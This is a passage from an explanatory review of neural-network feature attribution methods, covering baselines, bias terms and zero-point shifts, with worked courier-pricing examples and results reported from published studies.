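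The remedy also provides a baseline for the many methods that attribute the output to features in an intermediate layer instead of to pixels. Cui and Fan run the black image through the earlier layers and use the resulting features at the chosen layer as the baseline, so the offset is still the detector's output for a black image. They compare mainly against ODAM, which multiplies each intermediate feature by the output's slope with respect to that feature. This amounts to using a baseline where all the intermediate features are zero. Nobody knows which image, if any, would produce those features, so nobody can say which image ODAM's attributions are relative to.

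### What the attribution error can detect

Cui and Fan propose comparing explanations by their attribution error, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in output they are supposed to explain. This is the size of the residual when the baseline output is used as the offset. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended checking this gap, but only to decide whether to use more integration steps. Cui and Fan want it to replace the usual tests of quality, such as comparing a heat map with the object's outline or removing features and seeing how the output changes.

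They tested DETR on 1,194 images from COCO, a standard collection of photographs. They applied integrated gradients to the features from ResNet, an early part of the model, and from the model's encoder, which is closer to the output. They used 256 steps, then 2,000 when the error exceeded half of the difference to be explained.

| Output explained | ODAM | Integrated gradients, ResNet | Integrated gradients, encoder |
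| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class probability | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Class score before softmax | 15.8 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Left edge of box | 345 | 96 | 29 |
| Top edge | 160 | 59 | 19 |
| Right edge | 177 | 99 | 30 |
| Bottom edge | 341 | 49 | 15 |

ODAM took about 3 minutes per row, compared with 30 to 78 minutes for the encoder features and 116 to 266 minutes for the ResNet features. The ResNet errors are large even by Cui and Fan's own standard, since an error of 0.27 is more than a quarter of the range of a probability. Cui and Fan attribute the better encoder results to the shorter and less curved route from those features to the output.

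A second experiment compared five depths of the classifier VGG on 5,000 images. The errors of integrated gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. LayerCAM, a relative of ODAM that discards negative slopes, had errors from 17 at the deepest stage to 288 at the shallowest. Its sum could hardly have been correct, since it counted what raised the score and left out much of what lowered it. Keeping the negative slopes reduced the errors to between 0.9 and 9.3.

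Cui and Fan concede that comparing their method with ODAM is, strictly speaking, improper, because the baselines differ. If a method explains the output relative to a layer of zeros but is scored against the output for a black image, the error includes the gap between those two baseline outputs. That gap would remain even if ODAM had no numerical error. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of ODAM's error comes from taking a single step and how much from its different offset.

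A deeper weakness of the score is that a trivial method gets an attribution error of exactly zero for every model and every image. The method needs only two runs of the model, one on the input and one on the baseline, and divides the difference in output equally among the features. In the courier's original price list, it gives distance and parcels 5.5 each instead of 8 and 3. On DETR it would beat every entry in the table, even though its heat map would be one uniform colour.

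Completeness is a single equation, so with thousands of features it barely constrains the individual attributions. Sensible methods can satisfy it and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign 1/2 to each feature. Both methods have an offset of 0 and no error, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective".

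Errors can also cancel. For example, suppose a model returns F(x₁) − F(x₂), where F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is the flat function from earlier. The output is 0 at both (2, 2) and the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients correctly gives 1 to the first feature and −1 to the second. Gradient times input gives 0 to both because both slopes are 0, yet its attribution error is also 0. In an image with many thousands of pixels, some of which raise the score and some of which lower it, there are many ways for errors to cancel.

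A different requirement, that a feature the model ignores must get no attribution, rules out the equal split. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, need several requirements to single out integrated gradients. One of their sets combines completeness with this requirement, linearity (the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions) and a condition on how the method must treat symmetric features. They also note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original paper's claims of uniqueness. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, likewise distinguish a small error from a correct division. By their analysis, DeepLIFT and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which both pass the output back through the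 network layer by layer, achieve a small error but not a correct division, because they spread the effects of curvature over features that didn't cause them.

So the attribution error is a good test of arithmetic. If integrated gradients leaves a large error, the user needs more steps, but a small error gives no reason to prefer one method's way of dividing the output among features to another's. Cui and Fan's results contain a hint of this. Their heat maps from shallow and deep layers look very different but all have small errors, and they conclude that no layer is better than another. That may be true, since each map divides the output among different features, but the errors would have been just as small if some of the maps had been wrong.

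### Four questions about one temperature map

*Carefully choose the baseline* starts with a network that estimates global mean temperature. The data come from 80 runs of a climate model covering 1850 to 2100. The input is a 10,512-pixel map of surface air temperature for one year of one run, and the target is the global mean temperature for that year, averaged over all the runs. To predict it, the network must separate the warming or cooling caused by greenhouse gases, volcanoes and other outside influences from the random weather of the individual run. The network has two hidden layers, of eight and five units, and its average error on the ten runs kept for testing was about 0.07°C.

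The study then explains one prediction, 15.4°C for the year 2022 in one of those runs, from four baselines:

| Baseline map | Output there | Attributions sum to | What they explain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4 | Why the planet isn't at freezing point |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3 | Why 2022 is warmer than the 19th century |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3 | Why 2022 is cooler than 2025 |
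| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6 | Why 2022 is cooler than the end of the century |

From the zero baseline, most of the credit goes to the belt between 55°S and 55°N. The study interprets this as the network having learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the planet above freezing. From the 1850–1880 baseline, the Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean and the northern Pacific stand out. The Himalayas get little credit from the zero baseline, and many tropical regions that matter in the zero-baseline map disappear from the other three maps. A climate scientist looking for signs of global warming would learn little from the zero-baseline map.

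Large temperature differences do not always get large attributions in these maps. High latitudes warmed a great deal after 1880 but get almost no attribution, perhaps because their temperatures vary too much from year to year to be a reliable guide. The strong El Niño–Southern Oscillation pattern in the tropical Pacific in 2025 does not show up in the attributions relative to that year. The network appears to have learned that this pattern is weather rather than part of the forced trend.

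The zero baseline is the only one of the four that satisfies the near-zero rule, and it does so only because the network reports its results in degrees Celsius. If the network used kelvin, the output at that baseline would be about 273 and the prediction about 288.6. The attributions would be the same, because they would still divide a difference of 15.4, but the baseline would fail the rule. A map of 0°C everywhere is also unlike anything in the training data. For regression, where the output has no natural zero, following the rule can mean choosing the least interesting comparison.

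The study repeated the exercise with Deep SHAP, an approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, and got almost identical maps whenever the baseline was the same. In this example, changing the baseline affected the maps far more than changing the method did. The study therefore recommends using the same baseline when comparing methods, as Sarpong and Commey also do. The close agreement between methods probably depends on the task being nearly linear, and the evidence comes from one input to one small network. The dependence on the baseline is more general, since completeness alone forces the sum of the attributions to change from 15.4 to −2.6.

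*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* repeats the change of baseline on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions trace a butterfly shape with two lobes. A network predicts the three variables a short time ahead almost perfectly. With the average state as the baseline, integrated gradients treats the two lobes roughly alike. With a state at the far left edge of the left lobe as the baseline, the same method applied to the same network gives nearby states almost no importance, and the importance grows towards the right lobe. The review concludes that neither result is wrong, and that an "important" variable may simply be one whose value lies far from the baseline.

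These Lorenz maps show the sum of the absolute values of each variable's attributions to all three outputs. The sums are easier to plot, but they no longer equal a difference between two outputs, so a reader can't recover the offset from them.

### Features that sit at the baseline

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) makes the attribution zero for any feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels always get zero attribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this for a photograph of a killer whale, where the black parts of the animal are missing from the heat map. In its medical example, a patient's blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal, but the baseline is also 0, so blood sugar gets no share of the predicted risk.

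Integrated gradients is meant to give no credit to a feature at its baseline value, because that value represents the feature's absence. But black sometimes indicates that an object is absent and sometimes is the object's colour, and a single baseline can't account for both.

A toy whale detector shows where the missing credit goes. It takes two pixels as input, a dark patch with brightness d and a white patch with brightness w, and returns (1 − d) × w. For a whale, d = 0 and w = 1, so the output is 1.

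| Baseline | Offset | Dark patch | White patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black image | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White image | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey image, halfway between | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Black and white, attributions averaged | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The detector needs both patches, but integrated gradients attributes its whole output to the white patch when the baseline is black and to the dark patch when it is white. Both baselines score exactly zero, so the near-zero rule doesn't flag either. If the detector responded only to darkness and returned 1 − d, the whole output of 1 would be in the offset with a black baseline, and the rule would flag the problem.

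A baseline of random noise avoids using one colour for every pixel. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that noise can also have a near-zero score but is unlike any image the network was trained on, and judges the resulting explanations no more meaningful than those from a black baseline. A random pixel may also match the input and so receive zero attribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* considers two more options, each with a drawback. The valid image that differs most from the input avoids the blindness to matching pixels but carries a lot of information about the input. A blurred copy of the input favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.

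### Averaging over many baselines

The remaining option is to use many baselines and average the attributions. For each baseline, the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). Averaging both sides shows what happens to the offset:

sum of the averaged attributions = F(x) − average of F(x′)

The new offset is the average output over the baselines, the same kind of constant as SHAP's average prediction. As before, it can differ from the output at the average baseline, which is why the grey image and the averaged attributions have different offsets in the whale table.

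Expected gradients, the best-known method of this kind, computes each gradient at a random point on the line between the input and a randomly drawn baseline. This avoids a full integration for every baseline, but the residual now depends on the random choice of baselines as well as points. Drawing more samples reduces the error from both.

Averaging over baselines removes the dependence on one arbitrary image, but it can make the offset harder to interpret. Suppose a classifier returns 0 for half of the baselines and 1 for the other half. The offset is 0.5, although the classifier never returns 0.5 for any baseline. For an input with an output of 1, the attributions sum to 0.5 because they average attributions that explain a difference of 1 with attributions that explain a difference of 0.

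The choice of distribution matters as much as the choice of a single baseline. If the baselines come from the training data, the offset is the average prediction. A common alternative, described by Deng and colleagues, adds random noise to the input itself. They favour it because no pixel is then much further from its baseline than any other, so bright pixels don't get larger attributions just for being bright. But the offset is then close to the output. For the courier's original price list, noise centred on the customer's order makes both attributions average out to 0, the same result as using the order itself as the baseline. A curved model leaves some difference between the output and the offset to divide among the features, but very little if the noise is small. The resulting map may still rank the right pixels highest, since a ranking doesn't depend on the total. But it can't explain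 why the score is high, because the baselines score about as high as the input.

Something similar happened in the Lorenz-63 experiments when SHAP drew its replacement values from real states close to the one it was explaining. The pattern of importance resembled that of the plain slopes, because the baselines were so close to the input that SHAP was measuring how the forecast responds to small changes.

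### Who reads the offset

All these cases support the view that the offset determines which question the attributions answer. An offset of 14.1°C is used to explain why 2022 is warmer than the 19th century, and one of 18°C to explain why it is cooler than the end of the 21st. On this view there is no correct offset, and the user should choose the baseline that fits her question. *Carefully choose the baseline* counts the lack of a single answer as an advantage, because one network can then serve several lines of research.

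People will probably read the map as an explanation of the whole output anyway. A heat map has no place for a constant, and its colours don't distinguish a comparison with 0°C from a comparison with 14.1°C. Specialists slip into the same reading. Sundararajan and colleagues write that the attributions for the chemistry model add up to the final prediction score, but they don't give the model's score at the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* states the completeness equation correctly and then says that adding up the attributions recovers "the output value itself". These examples don't show how ordinary users read the maps, but if the people who explain the method leave out the baseline, their readers probably will too.

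Better labels would help. Cui and Fan scale the colours of each map by its largest attribution, so a map can look equally vivid whether it divides a tiny difference or a large one. But under each image they also print the difference, the sum of the attributions and the error, and they draw the detector's boxes for the black image and the real one side by side. Readers can then see that the attributions explain how the box got from one position to the other.

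Integrated gradients cannot explain the first of those boxes, whatever label is used. If the input is the black image, every pixel gets exactly zero attribution, yet DETR still draws boxes and assigns classes. Those outputs must come from the network's learned parameters, which receive no attribution.

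## Bias terms: the part of the output that gradients leave out

A network's output for an all-zero input comes from constants that its layers add, mostly bias terms. These constants also contribute to the output for every other input, but gradient times input leaves them out. For ReLU networks, a short calculation shows how much it leaves out and which biases contribute to that amount.

### A price list with thresholds

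Suppose the courier makes the first kilometre free and adds a surcharge for large orders:

f = 10 + 2·ReLU(km − 1) + 3·ReLU(parcels) + 4·ReLU(km + parcels − 6)

This formula is a two-layer neural network. The hidden layer has three units, with biases of −1, 0 and −6. The output layer multiplies the units' outputs by 2, 3 and 4 and adds a bias of 10.

For one parcel over 4 kilometres, the surcharge unit receives 4 + 1 − 6 = −1, so it is off. The other two units are on and pass their values through unchanged. For this order and others near it, the formula simplifies to

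f = 10 + 2(km − 1) + 3·parcels = 2·km + 3·parcels + 8

The price is 19. Gradient times input attributes 8 to distance and 3 to the parcel. The remaining 8 is unattributed and equals the fixed charge minus the value of the free kilometre.

For two parcels over 6 kilometres, all three units are on:

f = 10 + 2(km − 1) + 3·parcels + 4(km + parcels − 6) = 6·km + 7·parcels − 16

The price is 34, but gradient times input assigns 36 to distance and 14 to the parcels. These attributions sum to 50, so the leftover is −16.

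Every ReLU network simplifies in this way. Around almost any input x,

output = W(x)·x + b(x)

where the slopes W(x) and the constant b(x) stay the same until some unit switches on or off. Gradient times input divides up W(x)·x and leaves b(x). Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, gives the constant for a network with L layers:

b(x) = b_L + W_L D_{L−1} b_{L−1} + W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} D_{L−2} b_{L−2} + …

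Here W_l and b_l are the weights and biases of layer l, and D_l is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. A bias therefore contributes only what reaches the output through active units. For the small order, b(x) = 10 + 2·(−1) + 3·0 = 8. For the larger order, the surcharge unit adds 4·(−6) = −24.

### Credit for each bias

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, divide b(x) among the individual biases. They start with a ReLU network without biases. If all its inputs grow by 1 per cent, so does its output. Calculated from the gradient, the same rise is 1 per cent of the sum of gradient times input, so that sum must equal the whole output.

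A network with biases becomes a network without them if we treat each bias as a weight on an extra input that is always 1. The same argument then gives

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

Each bias's attribution is its value times the gradient of the output with respect to that bias. For the courier's small order, the attributions are 10 for the output bias, −2 for the free kilometre and 0 for the surcharge threshold. For the larger order, the threshold's attribution is −24.

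Srinivas and Fleuret want the extra entries because one number per feature is not enough. A linear formula in D features has D slopes and a constant, or D + 1 numbers. They prove that, in general, no list of D numbers can both depend only on the linear formula that applies at the input and let a reader recover the output from the list and the input. Slopes fail the second requirement, since two couriers with the same rates but different fixed charges have the same slopes. Integrated gradients fails the first, because its attributions can change while the formula stays the same. In their example, the formula 3x₁ + x₂ applies at both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), but the method attributes more to x₂ at the first point (3.5, against 2.5 for x₁) and more to x₁ at the second (10, against 6 for x₂). They call this counter-intuitive, but it is less so for a reader who wants a comparison with zero, because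 the line from zero to either point starts in a region where the formula is x₁ + 3x₂.

Srinivas and Fleuret prefer the full decomposition to integrated gradients because it needs no baseline, but its bias entries don't ensure that a feature gets credit for a change it causes. For the flat function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from earlier, the output at x = 2 is 1, which gradient times input left unattributed. The full decomposition credits it to the output bias and gives the feature 0. At x = 0, the feature again gets 0, while the output bias gets 1 and the hidden bias gets −1. The entries add up to the output at both points, but as x increases from 0 to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 1, the only entry that differs between the two points is the hidden bias's.

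The credits can miss the effect of a bias, just as they can miss the effect of a feature. In the small order, the surcharge threshold of −6 gets a credit of 0 because its unit is off, yet the threshold is the reason the customer pays no surcharge. If the courier abolished it, the unit would switch on and the price would rise from 19 to 39.

The credit each bias gets also depends on how the network is built. Armenta gives the example of g(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1, which equals x everywhere. At x = 2, its biases get −1, 0 and 1. A network that returns x directly has no biases to credit. The total is 0 in both cases, because b(x) is the output minus the slopes times the inputs and so depends only on the function near x. At x = 1, where both ReLUs switch, the total can also be wrong. Under the usual convention that a ReLU has zero slope at zero, the calculation gives 0 to the feature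 and 1 to the biases.

### Biases that are not parameters

Other kinds of unit leave a constant behind even if their layer has no bias. A sigmoid, for example, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At 2 it returns 0.88, but its slope is only 0.105, so slope times input accounts for 0.21 and leaves 0.67. At 6, where the curve is nearly flat, slope times input accounts for 0.01 of an output of almost 1. Srinivas and Fleuret call the leftover an implicit bias and include it with the other biases. For a unit σ with input z, the implicit bias is σ(z) − σ′(z)·z, which is zero for a ReLU.

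They also count the averages stored by batch normalisation, a common layer that recentres and rescales each unit's activity. They observe that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones in practical networks. A program that counts only the parameters labelled "bias" can therefore miss most of b(x).

Armenta reports that in a numerical test on a three-layer sigmoid network, the decomposition was exact once it included the implicit biases. The test is useful for catching programming errors, but it couldn't have refuted the theory, because an implicit bias is defined as whatever the slope doesn't account for. The sum must therefore equal the network's output.

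A different choice of slope would make the implicit biases disappear. Armenta uses the chord, the straight line from the origin to the unit's actual output, whose slope is σ(z)/z. For a sigmoid with input 2, the slope is 0.44, and multiplying it by the input gives the full output of 0.88. For a ReLU, the chord and the tangent are the same line, but in networks of curved units, the size of the bias part depends partly on which line the method uses. The slope of a sigmoid's chord grows without bound as z approaches zero, because the sigmoid still returns about 0.5 there.

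### How much biases matter in image classifiers

Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, applied the decomposition to VGG-16, which gave a photograph of a gazelle a score of 23.7 for the correct class. At any layer, this score exactly equals the sum of the layer's activities times their gradients, plus the credits of all the biases above that layer.

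The biases of VGG-16 seem to matter little for its decisions. Setting all of them to zero lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The new scores were roughly the old ones multiplied by a constant below 1, which preserves the ranking of the classes but makes the network less confident. The test doesn't measure b(x), however, because setting a bias to zero also changes which units are on.

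The result doesn't carry over to most later networks. Of the more than 20 image classifiers in the survey, only the six without batch normalisation still worked after their biases were removed. ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation, gave the same gazelle a score of 18.3, yet in many layers the sum of each unit's activity times its slope was negative. The biases above those layers must therefore have contributed more than the entire score. Dividing only such a layer's share among its units would have explained a negative number, even though the network classified the image as a gazelle with high confidence.

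### Keep it, spread it or let it absorb relevance

Methods treat b(x) differently. Armenta keeps it separate, in a table with one row per class, one column per feature and a last column for all the biases together. Each row sums to the score for its class. The table has the same shape for every network with the same inputs and classes, which makes different designs directly comparable.

Srinivas and Fleuret spread the bias credits over the image to get a single heat map, which they call FullGrad. This is possible because a convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position and adds its bias each time, so the credits for that bias form a grid that can be laid over the image. They take the absolute value of each grid, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the image, and then add the grids together.

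The resulting map no longer sums to the output. Taking absolute values also makes credits add up when they should cancel. In the example of g(x) = x at x = 2, credits of −1 and 1 would count as 2, although the function has no constant. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that the map is approximate and that it did poorly on a test that involved turning an image of an 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, where the sign of the evidence mattered.

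FullGrad did better than its competitors in tests that blacked out the lowest-ranked pixels, and in tests that removed the top-ranked pixels and retrained the network. Grabska-Barwińska questions whether the biases explain this. In VGG-16, maps made from a layer's activities outperformed maps made from its biases at every layer, and combining the activity maps of the top three layers beat a version of FullGrad. The more likely explanation is that FullGrad combines information from many layers.

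Tabular data has no spatial grid to guide spreading a bias term across the inputs. The courier's fixed charge has no location, so dividing it between distance and parcels needs an arbitrary rule.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, lets the biases absorb part of the output on the way down. It starts with the score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time, under the name "relevance". Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, gives the rule for the relevance Rᵢ that reaches unit i:

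Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · wⱼᵢaᵢ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)), with zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢaᵢ + bⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activity of unit i, wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to j, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each unit j divides its relevance among the units below it in proportion to what they contributed to its total, zⱼ. That total includes the bias bⱼ, so a share bⱼ/zⱼ of the relevance goes to the bias and is not passed down.

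For the courier's small order, the output unit starts with a relevance of 19, the sum of 6 for distance, 3 for the parcel and a bias of 10. Ignoring ε, it passes on the 6 and the 3, and its bias absorbs the 10. The distance unit receives the 6. Its own total is 3, from 4 kilometres and a bias of −1, so it passes 6 × 4/3 = 8 to distance, and its bias absorbs 6 × (−1/3) = −2. A negative bias thus makes a feature receive more relevance than the unit above it had.

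LRP ends with 8 and 3, the same as gradient times input, and the biases absorb 8 in total. The two methods agree in this way for every ReLU network if ε is negligible, as Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, note from earlier work. If a programmer leaves the biases out of the denominators, the features absorb the constant instead:

| Treatment of the bias part | Distance | Parcels | Biases |
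| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported separately | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Divided equally between the features | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| LRP, biases in the denominators | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| LRP, biases left out of the denominators | 12.67 | 6.33 | 0 |

The last row attributes two thirds of the fixed charge to distance, although the charge does not depend on distance. Two implementations of LRP can therefore give different attributions just because one includes the bias in the denominator and the other does not.

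### Training without biases

Hesse and colleagues remove the problem by training networks without biases. If the input to such a network doubles, the total at every unit doubles too, so no unit switches on or off. The slopes are therefore the same all along the line from zero to the input, and the average slope used in integrated gradients equals the slope at the input. Gradient times input then gives the same result as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, but requires only one gradient calculation instead of dozens or hundreds.

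Three image classifiers were trained with and without biases on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct category is among the network's five highest-scoring categories. The gap is the average relative difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without | Gap with biases | Without |
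| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal. That is fair for VGG-16, but the error rate of ResNet-50 rises by about a fifth, from 7.4 to 8.9 per cent.

A network without biases would be of little use for pricing courier deliveries, because it cannot represent a fixed charge, a free kilometre or a threshold, and doubling the order always exactly doubles the price. This is less of a problem for a classifier, because only the ranking of its scores matters, and doubling all the scores keeps the ranking. Lowering a photograph's contrast by multiplying every input by the same factor also cannot change the classifier's answer, whereas the accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet dropped sharply when contrast was lowered this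 way.

A network without biases returns zero for every class when its input is all zeros, so the offset is always 0 and the attributions add up to the whole output. However, Hesse and colleagues list the fixed zero baseline as a drawback because it neglects features with values near zero, as a black baseline image does.

A network without bias terms may still have a nearly constant offset. Hesse and colleagues suspect that their networks learn to make up for the missing biases by some kind of averaging over a layer. If most photographs have a similar overall level of activity, an average over many pixels is nearly constant and can act as a bias. Gradient times input would then divide this offset among the pixels. The attributions would still sum to the output, but part of each pixel's attribution would come from the offset.

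Grabska-Barwińska instead took trained networks and shrank their biases to zero during further training. VGG-16 recovered its full accuracy and ResNet-50 recovered more than 99 per cent of it. At every layer of the new ResNet-50, the activities times their slopes summed to the gazelle's score, which was now 20.2. The maps became better at showing which regions counted for and against a class. But the maps from the top two layers, which were the best in the original network, did not improve, and Grabska-Barwińska concludes that a complete decomposition is not essential for interpretability.

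### Products and divisions in transformers

The split into W(x)·x and b(x) does not hold in transformers. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) traces the problem to layers that multiply or divide one input-dependent quantity by another.

The courier charges 10 plus 2 per parcel-kilometre, so carrying one parcel 4 kilometres costs 18. Gradient times input attributes 8 to the distance and 8 to the number of parcels. Because the tariff multiplies these two features, the method counts the variable charge of 8 twice and leaves a remainder of 2 instead of the fixed charge of 10. Mehri and colleagues prove that this doubling happens whenever a layer multiplies two quantities that each satisfy the full-gradient identity.

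When a function divides one input by another, their gradient-times-input attributions cancel. If kilometres divided by parcels equals 4, distance gets 4, parcels get −4, and the whole output of 4 is unattributed. Layer normalisation, which transformers use throughout, subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their spread. Doubling the values hardly changes the result, so gradient times input sums to almost zero, and nearly all of the layer's output would count as implicit bias.

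LibraGrad changes the gradient computation but not the network's output. It holds constant the divisor in layer normalisation, the attention weights (which determine how much each position in the input takes from every other position) and the gates in activation functions such as GELU. Holding a gate constant replaces the slope of the tangent with the slope of the chord from the origin. Where two branches multiply each other, LibraGrad halves the gradient through each. With these changes, the features and the explicit biases together account for the whole output.

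For the parcel-kilometre tariff, halving both slopes gives 4 and 4, as integrated gradients does. Treating distance as a constant gives distance 0 and the other input 8. Both versions leave exactly the fixed charge of 10 unattributed, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. The choice affects attributions in attention layers, where a word or image patch may matter because it directs attention to another one. LibraGrad gives it no credit for that.

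Mehri and colleagues tested the method on ViT-B, an image transformer, by covering the parts of each image that a map ranked highest and measuring how much the predictions worsened. FullGrad+'s average score across four image datasets rose from 48.1 to 62.8 (higher is better). The average for plain gradient times input rose only from 37.0 to 38.1, and its score fell on one of the datasets, a set of medical X-rays.

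If accounting for the whole output were the main reason for the improvement, gradient times input should have gained more. FullGrad+ adds up gradient times input at every layer as well as the credits of all the biases, so its scores don't sum to the output. In a network with 12 layers and no biases, they would total 12 times the output. As with FullGrad, the advantage seems to come from collecting evidence at many layers, and repairing the slopes improves that evidence.

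### Whether the bias part is unexplained

Mehri and colleagues write that an attribution satisfying the full-gradient identity leaves "no unexplained residual". That is right as bookkeeping, since a program can compute b(x) exactly and list the biases it came from. But unlike the courier's fixed charge of 10, b(x) depends on the input even though no feature's value multiplies it, because the input determines which units are on.

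| Order | Price | Gradient times input | b(x) | Integrated gradients from zero | Price of the zero order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 km, 1 parcel | 19 | 8 and 3 | 8 | 6 and 3 | 10 |
| 6 km, 2 parcels | 34 | 36 and 14 | −16 | 16 and 8 | 10 |

The larger order includes a surcharge of 8 because kilometres plus parcels exceed the threshold of 6 by 2 units. Gradient times input attributes 32 to the features because it counts all 8 units, and the bias term contributes −24 to offset the 6 units below the threshold. Neither amount appears on a bill. Integrated gradients divides the actual surcharge of 8 into 6 for distance and 2 for parcels.

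With the zero order as baseline, 10 of b(x) is a reference level in both rows. The remainder is −2 for the small order and −26 for the larger one, so gradient times input attributes 2 and 26 more to the features in total than integrated gradients does. This remainder is unexplained, because listing the biases shows which thresholds the order crossed but not how much distance and parcels each contributed to the crossing. A customer who only wants to know what another kilometre would cost can ignore the remainder, since the slope of 6 is correct for her order.

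In other cases a bias accounts for the whole output. Hao built a small network by hand to decide whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its score for "true" depends on the letters, while a bias fixes its score for "false" at about 0.22. For the string aabbb the answer is "false", and all five attribution methods in the study, including LRP and integrated gradients, give every letter zero for that score. The zeros are correct because no letter can change that score, but they don't explain the answer, which is "false" only because the b's pushed the "true" score below 0.22. To credit the letters, one has to attribute the difference between the two scores, and the bias then acts as the threshold that the "true" score had to reach.

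## Moving a feature's zero point: same predictions, different offset

How much of an output counts as a constant also depends on where each feature's scale starts. Suppose the courier, whose price is f = 10 + 2a + 3b, starts measuring every trip from a garage 5 kilometres behind its depot. A distance of a now appears in the records as a′ = a + 5. To keep its prices the same, the courier rewrites the formula:

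f = 10 + 2(a′ − 5) + 3b = 2a′ + 3b

Every order still costs the same. The order of one parcel over 4 kilometres now has a′ = 9 and b = 1, and its price is still 21. But multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value now attributes 18 to distance instead of 8, and the offset falls from 10 to 0.

The baseline changed. Zero on the new scale means a trip of −5 kilometres, one of the impossible orders used earlier to remove the offset.

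Attributions measured from the average order don't change. The average distance was 3 and is now 8, so the attribution to distance is 2 × (9 − 8) = 2, as before, and the offset is still 22. Changing the size of the unit doesn't affect attributions either. In metres, the coefficient is 0.002 and the distance is 4,000, so their product is still 8.

Moving a feature's zero point changes its attribution in any differentiable model. If we add m to a feature and adjust the model to keep its predictions the same, the feature's slope w doesn't change, but its gradient times input rises by w × m and the offset falls by the same amount. Unless w is zero, we can give the feature any attribution by choosing m.

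### Two networks that read the same digits

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits, drawn in white on black. Each input pixel ranged from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then built a second network that took the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0.

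The second network has the same weights as the first and differs only in the biases of its first layer. If a unit has weights w and bias b₁, and m is the shift, its new bias is

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

The shift adds w·m to the unit's total and the new bias takes it away again. Every later layer therefore receives the same numbers as before. Both networks give the same output for every image, with an accuracy of 98.3 per cent, and their slopes are also identical. Their heat maps were not always the same:

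| Method | Reference point | Maps for the two networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient alone, Guided Backprop, PatternNet | None | Same |
| Gradient times input | Zero, implicitly | Different |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Zero, implicitly | Different |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | All zeros in both encodings | Different |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Smallest pixel value, taken after the shift | Same |
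| PatternAttribution | Computed from how the data vary | Same |

The middle rows went wrong because zero means black in the first network's encoding and white in the second's. Gradient times input therefore gives nothing to the black background in the first network and nothing to the digit's pure white pixels in the second. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline compares the digit with a black image in the first case and a white one in the second. Both sets of attributions satisfy completeness, but they add up to different totals.

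The credits that Srinivas and Fleuret give to individual biases also depend on the encoding, since changing the encoding changes the first-layer biases but not the slopes. Kindermans and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, which averages a method's maps over noisy copies of the image, inherits any sensitivity to the encoding that the method has.

The black baseline gave the same attributions after the shift because the shift was the same for every pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead, the old black image became a checkerboard, but their black baseline was still a uniform image. The boxes then appeared in the heat maps for both baselines.

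They could also choose what image the attribution map showed. For one digit, they divided a hand-drawn cat by the slopes, pixel by pixel, and subtracted the digit's pixel values. Adding the result to the data makes gradient times input for that digit equal to the cat. They capped the shift at 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible, and a cat still appeared in the maps from gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either baseline.

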